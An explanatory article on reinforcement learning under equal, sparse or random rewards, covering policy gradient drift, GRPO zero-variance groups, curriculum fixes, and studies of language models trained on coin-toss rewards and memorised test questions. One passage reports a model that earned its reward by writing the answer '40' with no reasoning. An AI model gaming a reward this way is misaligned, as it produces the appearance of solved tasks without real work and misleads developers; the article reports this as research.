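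With two actions, "at least two" means both, but with the three guesses of the coin game, it doesn't rule out the agent abandoning one. In *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate*, Robertson, Chu and colleagues closed this gap by proving that the agent chooses every action infinitely often. They also dropped the assumption that average rewards differ, so the result covers ties. When all actions have the same average reward, every policy is optimal, so their other conclusion, convergence to optimal policies, is uninformative, and the policy can keep changing forever.

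### Selection, mutation and drift

If two variants of a gene are equally good for their carriers, their frequencies still change by chance from one generation to the next, which geneticists call genetic drift. In a finite population without new mutations, one variant eventually takes over. The chance that a variant takes over equals its initial frequency, just as in Cross's rule.

Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, make the comparison exact for two actions and small learning rates. Let x be the probability of the first action, r₁ and r₂ the average rewards, and α the learning rate. Then, leaving out a smaller term in the variance,

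average change in x = α × x(1 − x) × (r₁ − r₂) + ½α² × (1 − 2x) × m

variance of the change = α² × x(1 − x) × d₁

The term with r₁ − r₂ corresponds to natural selection, since it moves probability towards the better action. The term with 1 − 2x acts like mutation and pushes the policy back towards an even split. The variance corresponds to genetic drift.

If both actions have the same average reward r, selection disappears. If their rewards also have the same variance σ², and the baseline is h, then m and d₁ both equal σ² + (r − h)². The earlier results about baselines follow from this formula. Both quantities are zero, and the policy doesn't change, when rewards are constant and h equals r. Random rewards cause drift whatever the baseline is, because changing h doesn't remove σ².

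The mutation term appears even though the average update to the preferences is zero, because probabilities are a curved function of preferences. In the softmax example at p = 0.7, the new probability is 0.7124 with chance 0.7 or 0.6698 with chance 0.3, for an average of 0.6997.

Fabbricatore and Palyulin derived these equations for the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the policy. With two actions, it adds α(r − h)/x to d after the first action and subtracts α(r − h)/(1 − x) after the second. Rare actions therefore cause very large updates. If x is 0.99, the reward is 1, α is 0.1 and there is no baseline, taking the second action lowers d by 10 and raises that action's probability from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. Equations that assume small changes cannot describe a change this large.

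They also contain only the square of r − h, so they give the same result for a baseline that is 1 too low as for one that is 1 too high. Experiments in *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) show that the sign can matter a great deal. If the baseline is below the reward, the action just taken becomes more likely, however bad it was. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. If the baseline is above the reward, the action becomes less likely, and the agent keeps trying alternatives.

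In one test, an ordinary softmax policy chose between actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. It was run 15 times with a baseline 1 below the value that minimises the variance of the updates, and 15 times with a baseline 1 above it. Both baselines give the same variance, but some runs with the low baseline settled near the action with reward 0.7, while all the runs with the high baseline reached the best action. In another test, a policy trained with the natural gradient chose between rewards of 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. It was run 100 times at each of three step sizes, and the number of runs that got stuck on the action with reward 0 rose from 5 to 14 to 22 as the step size increased.

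These tests used unequal rewards. With equal rewards and no baseline, the natural gradient settles on one action even more easily, because no difference in reward pushes it towards another. Each time the agent repeats an action, the gap in preferences grows by at least α × r, so the chance of trying something else shrinks by a roughly constant factor. Those chances add up to a finite number, which leaves a positive probability that the agent never tries anything else. From any policy, the favoured action has at least some fixed chance of being repeated forever, so the agent eventually settles on one action for good. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that with positive rewards the natural gradient can settle on any single action, including the worst.

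The ordinary softmax update avoids this because it slows down as the policy becomes more certain. Even if an agent that started at 50 per cent took the same action 10,000 times in a row, with a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, it would still have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of taking the other action next. Probabilities fall no faster than in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, a property that Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent always takes the other action again eventually.

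A baseline can also make the natural gradient reach an optimal policy. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) proved this in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* for a baseline equal to the policy's expected reward. When every action gives the same reward, that baseline equals the reward, so the policy doesn't change.

### Rules with a fixed answer

A designer can predict how some algorithms respond to equal rewards. A value-based learner, for example, estimates the reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose every estimate starts at 5 and, once the learner has tried the action, becomes the average of the rewards received for it. In the coin game, the learner tries every guess once and gets a reward of 1 each time. Its estimates then all stay at 1, so its tie-breaking rule decides every later guess.

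If the estimates start at 0 instead, the first guess the learner tries gets an estimate of 1, and the learner never tries the others. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) includes explicit tie-breaking probabilities in its account of greedy choice, since the values alone don't determine what the agent does.

When rewards are random, luck can determine which guesses the learner keeps making. Suppose each guess pays $2 or nothing with equal probability, and the learner has tried each of them once. Any guess that paid $2 will always have a positive average, so the learner never returns to a guess that paid nothing, whose estimate stays at 0 even though it is just as good. Many programs prevent this by choosing at random in, say, 10 per cent of rounds.

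A designer can also change the objective so that it has a single best policy. One common addition is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being spread out:

objective = Σ π(a) × r(a) − β × Σ π(a) × ln π(a)

Here β sets the size of the bonus. The best policy makes π(a) proportional to exp(r(a)/β). If all rewards are equal, exp(r(a)/β) is the same for every action, so the best policy for any positive β is to choose uniformly at random.

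With a KL penalty instead, the best policy makes π(a) proportional to π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β), where π₀ is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. If every action has the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so the best policy is π₀ itself. Developers usually use the starting policy as the reference, so with equal rewards the penalty returns the agent to its starting policy.

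These facts describe the objectives, but an algorithm that estimates the gradient from samples can still wander. The two-action softmax shows this with a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline. Under a small-step approximation, an entropy bonus with β = 0.1 typically keeps the probability of the first action between about 22 and 78 per cent in the long run. With β = 0.01, the pull towards an even split is too weak near the extremes, and in the long run the agent spends more than nine tenths of its time with the probability of one action above 99 per cent. Subtracting a baseline of 1 removes the sampling noise from the updates and lets the policy settle at 50 per cent, so the bonus works as intended only if the updates are not too noisy for its size.

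In Friedman's urn, each draw adds balls of the colour the agent drew and also some of the other colour, and the proportion of each colour always converges to one half. Pemantle notes that this is true even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other.

The table compares the rules for two actions that always pay 1:

| Rule | What it updates | Long-run behaviour | Does chance decide? |
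|---|---|---|---|
| Cross's rule | Probabilities, in steps of fixed size | Always the same action | Yes, which action |
| Roth–Erev urn | Numbers of balls | A stable mixture | Yes, which mixture |
| Friedman's urn | Numbers of balls, in both colours | An even mixture | No |
| Softmax policy gradient, no baseline | Preferences | Ever longer spells near one action | Yes, at all times |
| Natural policy gradient, no baseline | Preferences, with large steps after rare actions | Always the same action | Yes, which action |
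| Either policy gradient, baseline of 1 | Preferences | The starting policy | No |
| Value-based learner, estimates starting at 5 | Estimated rewards | Whatever the tie-breaking rule picks | Only if the rule is random |
| Softmax with an entropy bonus and a baseline of 1 | Preferences | An even mixture | No |
| Softmax with a KL penalty and a baseline of 1 | Preferences | The reference policy | No |

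### Pigeons that received food for nothing

Psychologists had proposed the mechanism behind Cross's rule long before anyone programmed it. In *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner described how hungry pigeons behave when food arrives regardless of what they do. He kept the birds at 75 per cent of their normal weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and left it there for five seconds.

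Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird made two or three anticlockwise turns between deliveries. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

Skinner proposed that each bird happened to be doing something when the hopper appeared, and the food made it more likely to do that again. The bird was then more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthened the habit further. The same feedback drives Cross's rule to a single action when both actions give a reward of 1. It also accounts for the differences between the birds, since each one's habit would depend on what it happened to be doing at the early deliveries.

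J. E. R. Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and published the results in 1971 as *The "Superstition" Experiment*. They recorded what the birds did at each moment between food deliveries, instead of describing each bird's habit as a whole. They also compared free food with a schedule that required the birds to peck for it.

The birds showed two kinds of behaviour. In the early and middle parts of the interval between food deliveries, they did various things, such as turning or pacing along a wall. As the next delivery approached, nearly all of them began to peck, whether or not they had to peck to get the food. The turning and pacing had usually stopped by the time the food came, so the food could not have been rewarding those behaviours directly. Pecking did coincide with the food, but it was much the same from bird to bird, whereas accidental reward should have produced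 a different habit in each.

The order in which the habits appeared is even harder to explain on Skinner's account. In the early sessions, the birds often had their heads in the feeder opening when the food arrived. An algorithm that strengthens whatever came just before the reward would have kept them there, but pecking gradually took over. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the regular expectation of food brings out behaviour that pigeons already associate with eating. Unlike the agents in the coin game, the birds did not start with a set of equal actions, one of which would become a habit by luck.

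## How can learning start when every attempt so far has earned the same?

In the coin game that pays a dollar for every guess, the agent always earns the same reward, and no policy could earn more. In another game, a row of 20 switches pays 1 for one particular setting and 0 for every other. An agent that has tried 1,000 settings at random has almost certainly earned 0 each time, so its experience is the same as if every setting paid 0. But a policy that always chooses the right setting has an expected reward of 1.

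When a policy gradient method has no baseline and the reward is constant, individual updates are nonzero even though the true gradient is zero. With the switches, the true gradient points towards the right setting, but each update is proportional to the reward received, so every update is zero until the agent first succeeds.

### The cost of searching at random

An agent that sets every switch by tossing a coin succeeds with probability (½)²⁰. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average, which here is

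1 ÷ (½)²⁰ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

After a million tries, about 39 per cent of agents would still have earned nothing. Every extra switch doubles the average number of tries needed to earn a reward. Keeping a list of failed settings and never repeating one only halves that average, to about 524,000.

The search takes this long because a partly correct setting earns nothing. Suppose instead that the agent sets the switches in order, earns a reward for each correct one, and starts again after a mistake. It then needs at most 21 runs, since each failure shows which switch to change. Researchers call a reward sparse if it is zero for almost everything the agent does, and dense if it gives frequent feedback.

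A better starting policy also shortens the search. An agent that gets each of the 20 choices right with probability 0.7 needs about 1,250 tries on average, and one that gets each right with probability 0.9 needs about 8. Language models have already learned from a great deal of text when reinforcement learning starts, which is why a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end of a long chain of reasoning can work.

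### How GRPO compares answers

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, has the model write a group of G answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that modifies the method, gives the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁, …, r_G) ÷ (standard deviation of r₁, …, r_G)

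Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. With eight answers and rewards of 1 or 0, the possible values include these:

| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |

In a zero-variance group, where the answers are all correct or all wrong, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. Programs avoid this by making the advantage zero, either directly or by adding a small constant to the denominator.

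GRPO then changes the model to increase

average over tokens of [ min(ρA, clip(ρ) × A) − β × KL ]

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clip(ρ) keeps that ratio within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. For example, if a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.01, the first term stops raising it once it reaches 0.012. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. If A is zero, the first term is zero whatever ρ is, so the group's rewards don't update the model.

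When every possible answer really does earn the same reward, the model should stay unchanged instead of drifting. But it also stays unchanged when it has failed eight times in a row on a hard problem that it could learn to solve.

### How common are zero-variance groups?

If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a zero-variance group is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Probability of a correct answer | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
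|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Larger groups solve the problem for fairly easy questions but do little for very hard ones.

Groups in which every answer earns the same reward, called zero-variance groups, are common in practice. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, examined a training run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight answers per prompt. Of the run's 16,882 training steps, 58.77 per cent produced zero-variance groups, and the share rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late in training. Such a rise may come partly from the model's improvement, since *DAPO* found that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and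 RL Training*, trained models to call outside software and found that up to 80 per cent of prompts gave no gradient.

When every advantage is zero, only the KL term moves the model, and it pulls the model back towards the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 MATH problems that a small model had answered 512 times each, either always correctly or always wrongly. Training the model on these problems alone made the advantages vanish, and the KL term dominated the updates. If the model has not yet moved away from the reference, the KL term has no effect either. *DAPO* drops the KL term, so a group of attempts that all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update.

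### Finding differences that are already there

*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers all earned the same reward and samples more prompts until the batch is full of groups with both correct and wrong answers. The reward itself does not change. The discarded groups would have added nothing to the reward-driven update, so the benefit comes entirely from the prompts that replace them.

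When ByteDance's researchers added dynamic sampling to a 32-billion-parameter model's training, its average score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 42 to 50 per cent. This was the largest gain from any of their changes, but they added dynamic sampling last, so the size of the gain may depend on the earlier changes. In a separate comparison on a baseline set-up, training with dynamic sampling took fewer steps to reach the same performance, which roughly offset the extra sampling.

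Others have had less success with dynamic sampling. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it required more computation without improving accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the method can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only the worse ones. But *DAPO* discards whole groups, so the two papers may not have tested the same procedure. Liu and colleagues also found that dynamic sampling made training considerably slower in their work on tool-calling.

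They preferred to skip prompts before sampling any answers. If all the answers to a prompt were correct in one pass through the data, they usually had a more than 80 per cent chance of all being correct in the next, so sampling again was of little use. They also updated the model on only the most contrasting answers in each group. With both changes, training reached the same performance 1.7 times as fast on single requests and 2.6 times as fast on longer conversations. *Act Only When It Pays* found that uninformative prompts for reasoning tasks also tended to stay uninformative. Skipping prompts saves computation, but it doesn't help the model learn from them.

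*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out a similar limitation of discarding uniform groups. With a fixed group size, the hardest prompts nearly always give uniform groups, so training concentrates on problems of middling difficulty. With the 16 answers per prompt that *DAPO* used, a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time would be kept only about one time in seven. *Reinforce-Ada* gives such problems more samples instead. This also keeps the original reward, but the number of samples needed grows quickly as the success rate falls. A 95 per cent chance of at least one correct answer takes about 300 samples at a success rate of 1 per cent and 3,000 at 0.1 per cent.

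*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses each prompt's history to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each token is. It reports better average accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. The reward function again stays the same, and the method works only if a different temperature produces answers that earn different rewards.

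### Scoring answers that all earned the same

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, argue that zero-variance groups still contain useful information. Their method, RL-ZVP, makes answers more likely if the whole group was correct and less likely if the whole group was wrong. The size of the change depends on each token's entropy, which is high where the model spread probability over many possible tokens and low where it gave one token nearly all of it.

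The reward still determines whether tokens become more or less likely, but the differences between tokens come from entropy, so the weighting adds an objective other than expected reward. If every token of every wrong answer got the same negative score, the average update on a problem the model never solves would be zero, as with any constant reward. Weighting by entropy prevents the updates from cancelling. Whether this helps depends on whether entropy indicates which tokens matter. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) objects that entropy shows only how uncertain the model was, not whether the token helped.

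Le and colleagues found that RL-ZVP had higher average accuracy than GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks, with two sizes of model. Other groups' results are less encouraging. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), RL-ZVP beat a strong GRPO baseline by only 0.1 to 0.3 points in six comparisons. In *Distill Where You Fail* (2026), Han, Xiao and colleagues tested it on three models. On mathematics, it scored below GRPO every time, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. On programming, it was about equal to GRPO for one model and better by 4.0 and 5.6 points for the other two.

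Another approach is to compare an answer's reward with past rewards on similar prompts. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorts prompts into clusters by meaning, keeps a running record of the rewards in each cluster, and calculates the advantage partly from this record and partly from the current group. Suppose 30 per cent of past answers to similar prompts were correct, and the method uses only the record. The recorded rewards then have a standard deviation of about 0.46. Each answer in an all-wrong group gets an advantage of (0 − 0.3)/0.46, or about −0.65, and each answer in an all-correct group gets about +1.5.

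This method uses variation in the original reward between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it had an average mathematics score of 51.7, compared with 45.5 with GRPO. But the method changes the advantages in every group, so its effect on zero-variance groups may account for only part of the gain. On a problem that the model never solves, it also gives every answer the same score, which discourages the answers the model has just tried without indicating what would be better.

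### Training from zero

The hardest case is a task the model has never solved. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used a simple search problem to study this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches, each ten nodes long. The reward is 1 for the correct path and 0 otherwise.

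A model that could follow a branch without mistakes would be right one time in ten by picking a branch at random. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the study earned no reward, so it evidently had trouble following branches as well as choosing them.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods, and all four ended with a success rate of zero:

- **Dr. GRPO** is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Every answer earned 0, so every advantage was 0.
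- **VinePPO** estimates the value of each step of reasoning by completing the answer several times from just before the step and from just after it. Since none of the completions succeeded, every step appeared to change the chance of success from 0 to 0.
- **Progress rewards** do the same with completions written by another model, called the prover. Provers that could solve 65 and 85 per cent of the hard problems did give some steps a non-zero score, but the model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training.
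- **Best-of-N training** rewards success within several tries, like pass@k training, and should encourage variety. When nearly every answer is wrong, it puts very large negative weights on them, and this too led to repeated characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented the collapse, but the model still learned nothing.

Dr. GRPO, best-of-N training and VinePPO all use the original reward, though best-of-N applies it to a set of answers and VinePPO derives step scores from it. Progress rewards add a different objective by rewarding steps that would help the prover. All four methods solved an easier version with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. So they can improve on occasional success, but they could not produce a first success on the harder version.

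Changing the training problems worked, with no change to the reward rule. When half of the problems had five branches of five nodes, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs as well. Attempts at the easier problems earned varying rewards, which gave the algorithm something to learn from, and the skills it reinforced eventually produced correct answers to the hard ones.

Only some easy problems help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which is not enough when there are ten branches. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list and never learned to back out of a wrong branch. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. But mixing the hard type with all three easier types also worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which problems are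 suitable.

The study covers one kind of puzzle and one small model, and the remedy works only if the model can already solve some version of the task. Still, the study shows that a model can fail to learn a task it is capable of learning, since the same model and algorithm succeeded once the training set changed.

### Partial credit, teachers and novelty

A designer who has no easier problems can break up the hard ones. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model to turn each problem into a chain of sub-questions whose answers a program can check. If the model being trained usually fails a problem, it also gets the chain and earns credit for each correct sub-answer before its first mistake. With four sub-questions, getting the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, and getting everything right earns 1. Attempts that all end in a wrong answer can then earn different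 rewards.

This raised the average score on four benchmarks from 55.80 per cent with ordinary GRPO to 65.86 per cent. But the new reward is a different objective and can conflict with the original one. A model that gets the first sub-question wrong but the final answer right receives 0 under the new reward, when it would have received 1 under the old one.

A teacher model can also supply solutions. Han and colleagues use one only when every answer in a group is wrong. Their method scores each token by how much more likely it is under the teacher than under the student, and it also trains the student directly on correct solutions that the teacher wrote beforehand. The objective for these prompts is therefore to imitate the teacher. The three student models scored about 1 to 4 points higher on mathematics and 7 to 12 points higher on programming than they did with GRPO.

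Restricting the teacher to problems the student fails seems to matter. When Han and colleagues added the teacher's token scores to every prompt, two of the three students did slightly worse at mathematics than with GRPO alone. Imitation can hold a student back on problems where it could have found something better than the teacher's answer, but when none of the student's own answers succeed, the reward provides no signal that could conflict with the teacher's advice. *LatentRevise*, by Guo, Han and colleagues, replaces the teacher with the known correct answer, which guides revisions of the model's failed attempts.

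For agents that move through an environment, a common remedy is a bonus for novelty, such as

bonus = c ÷ √(number of visits to this situation)

A novelty bonus also changes the objective, although the bonus shrinks as the agent explores, so the original reward eventually matters most. Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, 100 steps from the exit. It takes 10,000 steps on average to get out if it moves at random, but it can walk straight there in 100 if it prefers places it has not visited. Novelty is much less useful with the 20 switches, because the agent cannot tell whether one new setting is closer to the right one than another, so the bonus only helps it avoid repeats.

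Long answers from a language model are more like the switches, because almost every one is new if we compare exact text. A useful bonus therefore needs a measure of whether two answers use the same idea. Best-of-N training encourages variety without such a measure, but it did not produce a first success on the star graphs.

### When the first success is a fluke

One correct answer in a group ends the zero-variance problem for that group, but what the model learns depends on how it reached that answer. In a group of eight, a single correct answer has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible, and GRPO reinforces guessing if the answer was a lucky guess.

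*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* shows that training a model on a problem it has repeatedly failed can make it worse at mathematics in general. The researchers took ten problems that a small model had failed eight times out of eight, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Three copies never earned a reward, and their scores on a general mathematics test stayed within about one point of the original 64 per cent. The other seven learned to get their problem right almost every time. Four of them improved on the general test and three got worse, one falling to 48 per cent.

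The copy that fell furthest had trained on a geometry problem with the answer 40. It earned its reward by writing 40 with no reasoning, and within 58 updates the average length of its responses had dropped from 511 tokens to 46.

The pattern also appears with larger training sets. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.1 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks before training. It averaged 35.5 per cent after training only on problems it had failed all eight times, and 47.6 per cent after training on problems it had solved at least once but not every time.

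## Can a language model improve when its rewards are random?

Suppose a developer trains a language model on mathematics problems but tosses a coin to decide each reward. An answer earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, whether it is right or wrong. The reward is trivial because every policy has an expected reward of 0.5.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO with random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI gained little from random rewards or got worse.

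Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points when the coin was biased so that 70, 30 or even 0.1 per cent of answers earned a reward, although the speed of improvement varied. When no answer earned a reward, the rewards in every group had zero variance and accuracy did not change.

An improvement can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers happening to be right. GRPO compares the answers in a group, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too. Each set of coin tosses used to assign the rewards is also as likely as the opposite set, which would reverse the sign of every advantage, so without clipping the average update from any group of answers is zero.

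### How clipping could favour familiar answers

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. Clipping stops pushing a rewarded token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its original value, and stops pushing a penalised token's probability down once it falls to 0.8 times its original value.

| Original probability | Upward push stops at | Downward push stops at |
|---|---|---|
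| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | No limit below 1 | 0.72 |

Random advantages raise each token's probability as often as they lower it. For the rare token, clipping limits both the increases and the decreases. For the common token, it limits only the decreases, because the probability would reach 1 before the ratio reached 1.2. The increases and decreases then no longer cancel, and the common token becomes more likely on average. The same is true of any token whose probability starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

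Shao and colleagues propose that this bias strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. To test this, they removed clipping in three ways. In one they switched it off, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch, which keeps every ratio at 1. None of these runs reproduced the gain within 650 steps. When they repeated the unclipped training with other seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

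Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, follow the true policy gradient closely. RLOO does this using the average reward of the other answers in the group as each answer's baseline. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, which use clipping. GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another.

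They also tried a problem with only two actions, both with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cannot explain this, because under random rewards every answer in a group has the same chance of getting each advantage. The advantages sum to zero, so each answer's average advantage is zero with or without the division. Clipping is therefore the more likely cause. A bias towards the answers a model already tends to give improves the model only if those answers are good.

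### A habit the model already had

Such a bias could be useful in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has an unusual tendency to write Python code, which it cannot run, and predict the output. The model did this in 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500. Its accuracy was 60.9 per cent with code and 28.0 per cent without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6 per cent.

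If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have produced nearly half of the reported gain, raising overall accuracy to about 59.5 per cent. The estimate is rough because the questions the model answered without code may have been harder. Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by making the model begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python. Accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent, so a bias towards code would not have helped that model.

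*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that irrelevant text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, so 49.4 per cent looks like a low starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object on these grounds to several claims about reinforcement learning, and argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

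Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found why the base model's score started low. The official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message, lowers the score because the base model had not been trained to use it. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned the model to the score it reached without the template. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains on Qwen models from random rewards need not reflect an improvement in capability.

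### Had the model seen the test questions?

Wu and colleagues also suspected that Qwen's training data contained the test. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6 per cent of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, another benchmark, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2 per cent correctly.

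This is strong evidence that the model had memorised many of the questions. To test whether memory explained the gains, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

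Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME competition support the same conclusion. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' training data ended, weak and spurious rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

However, the new benchmark differs from MATH-500 in other ways. Its problems are long calculations with nothing to interpret, so a habit that helps with competition questions might not help there. The failure on new arithmetic therefore doesn't prove that every gain on MATH-500 came from memory.

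*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's layers and argues that random-reward training acts through some of them to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. A model that had learned a better method would show the same pattern, so this criterion comes close to assuming the conclusion.

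### More confident, but not better informed

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) accept that clipping affects training but deny that it gives the model useful information. They derive an upper limit on how much clipping can contribute to the objective, and this limit shrinks as the learning rate does. The limit is loose for a real model because its constants involve dividing by the smallest probability the model gives any token.

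Chen and colleagues argue that clipping lowers entropy, which means the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers. Whether that helps depends on which answers the model already prefers. Suppose it answers 7 in 60 per cent of its attempts at a question and 8 in the rest. Concentrating on 7 raises accuracy if the correct answer is 7 and lowers it if the correct answer is 8. Consistent with this, they found that lowering entropy was not enough on its own to improve a model.

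They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters. If these gains are real, memorised test questions in Qwen-Math cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. If each answer is rewarded on a fair coin flip, a group of 16 with 12 right answers has two wrong ones rewarded on average, while a group with only 4 right answers has six. This explains why a strong model might suffer less from random rewards, but it is less clear why any model should gain.

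### The same answers and the same coin tosses

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of one model on identical material to separate the effect of the answers' quality from the effect of the model learning from them. Both versions were checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published copies saved at many points during its training. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training, which used mostly web text. The later one came from soon after the start of mid-training, which used more carefully selected material, including school-style mathematics.

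Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 new arithmetic word problems. Mao and colleagues then trained each checkpoint separately on each set of answers, using the same table of coin tosses, and tested the results on 200 other problems. They did this 16 times with fresh answers and tosses, for 64 runs in all.

| Author of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Range of accuracy after | Runs that lost accuracy |
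|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 0.5–9.5% | 7 of 16 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 1.5–80.0% | 9 of 16 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 0–14.0% | 4 of 16 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 10.5–57.0% | 2 of 16 |

On either set of answers, the coin rewarded the same wrong answers for both checkpoints, but the later checkpoint gained more on average. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance therefore can't explain the difference. The experiment doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' theory, which concerns models that train on their own answers. The source of the answers also seems to matter, since the later checkpoint gained more from its own answers than from the earlier checkpoint's.

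The experiment also used no clipping, so clipping is not necessary for a gain. Earlier runs by Mao and colleagues support this. They used ordinary GRPO, but the probabilities never moved far enough for clipping to take effect. With random rewards and groups of four, 5 of 15 runs still gained more than 10 points, and one gained 69.5.

With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average, but most runs lost accuracy. One run reached 80 per cent, and without it the average gain falls to 0.4 points. The gain of 13.7 points depends less on any single run, since 13 of the 16 runs improved.

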